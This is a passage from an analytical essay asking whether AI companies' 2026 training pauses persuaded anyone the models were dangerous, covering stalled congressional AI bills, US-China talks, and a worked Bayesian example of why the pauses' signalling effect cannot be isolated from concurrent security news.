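By the time OpenAI announced its first pause, many people in the industry were already asking for government help to slow down. The signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki. They wanted the US government to help create an international mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

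Congress paid attention but passed nothing. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals had a scheduled vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards.

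The companies didn't agree on what Congress should do. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. OpenAI's position fits poorly with the theory that it paused to win burdensome rules that would hold back its rivals. It fits better with the theory that OpenAI wanted to show that companies can regulate themselves, which would be a motive for pausing regardless of how dangerous Astra was.

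Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. By then, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). In late November there was still no consensus bill. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) attributes the delay to committees competing for control.

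In the week that OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump said that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that it had to keep its lead over China. Yet that same week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The agreement is very unlikely to have been a response to the pause, which became public only that Friday.

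Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are exaggerated. Other politicians may have believed the companies and still done nothing, because they feared China more or couldn't agree on who should write the law. A lack of legislation is therefore poor evidence that the pauses failed as signals.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the sacrifice

The pauses came amid a lot of other alarming news, so anyone who became more worried about AI that summer had several reasons. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic reported its own incidents on July 30, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on August 4. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus.

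Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading models are dangerous. News of a break-in is six times as likely if the models are dangerous, so the official's estimate rises to 60%. Then comes a pause that requires little sacrifice and is only 1.5 times as likely if the models are dangerous, which raises the estimate to 69%. A researcher who compared the official's views in early July and late August would find a large increase and might attribute it to the pause. Without the break-in, the same pause would have raised the estimate only from 20% to 27%.

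The companies may also have paused training in response to the letter and the public alarm. Roon, a popular commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". In that case, alarm and pauses would have risen together even if the pauses persuaded nobody.

Opinion polls could help, but pollsters do not seem to have asked comparable groups the same question just before and just after any of the pauses. The recorded reactions come mainly from politicians, journalists, AI specialists and people who comment online. These groups are more likely than most people to have already had firm views. Two months before Mythos was released, for example, Marcus had told readers not to panic about it.

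Even perfect polls would measure only how the public reacts to a small sacrifice. A low-danger developer could easily imitate a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, so the public would be right not to react much to one. Their lukewarm response doesn't show how people would react if a company stopped selling its best model for a year.

An experiment could separate people's reactions to a costly pause from their reactions to the news around it. Researchers could give all participants the same account of a break-in, then tell some that the company paused at a cost of 10 million dollars, others that the pause cost 10 billion dollars, and the rest that the company kept working. Quek's experiment on threats of war had a similar design.
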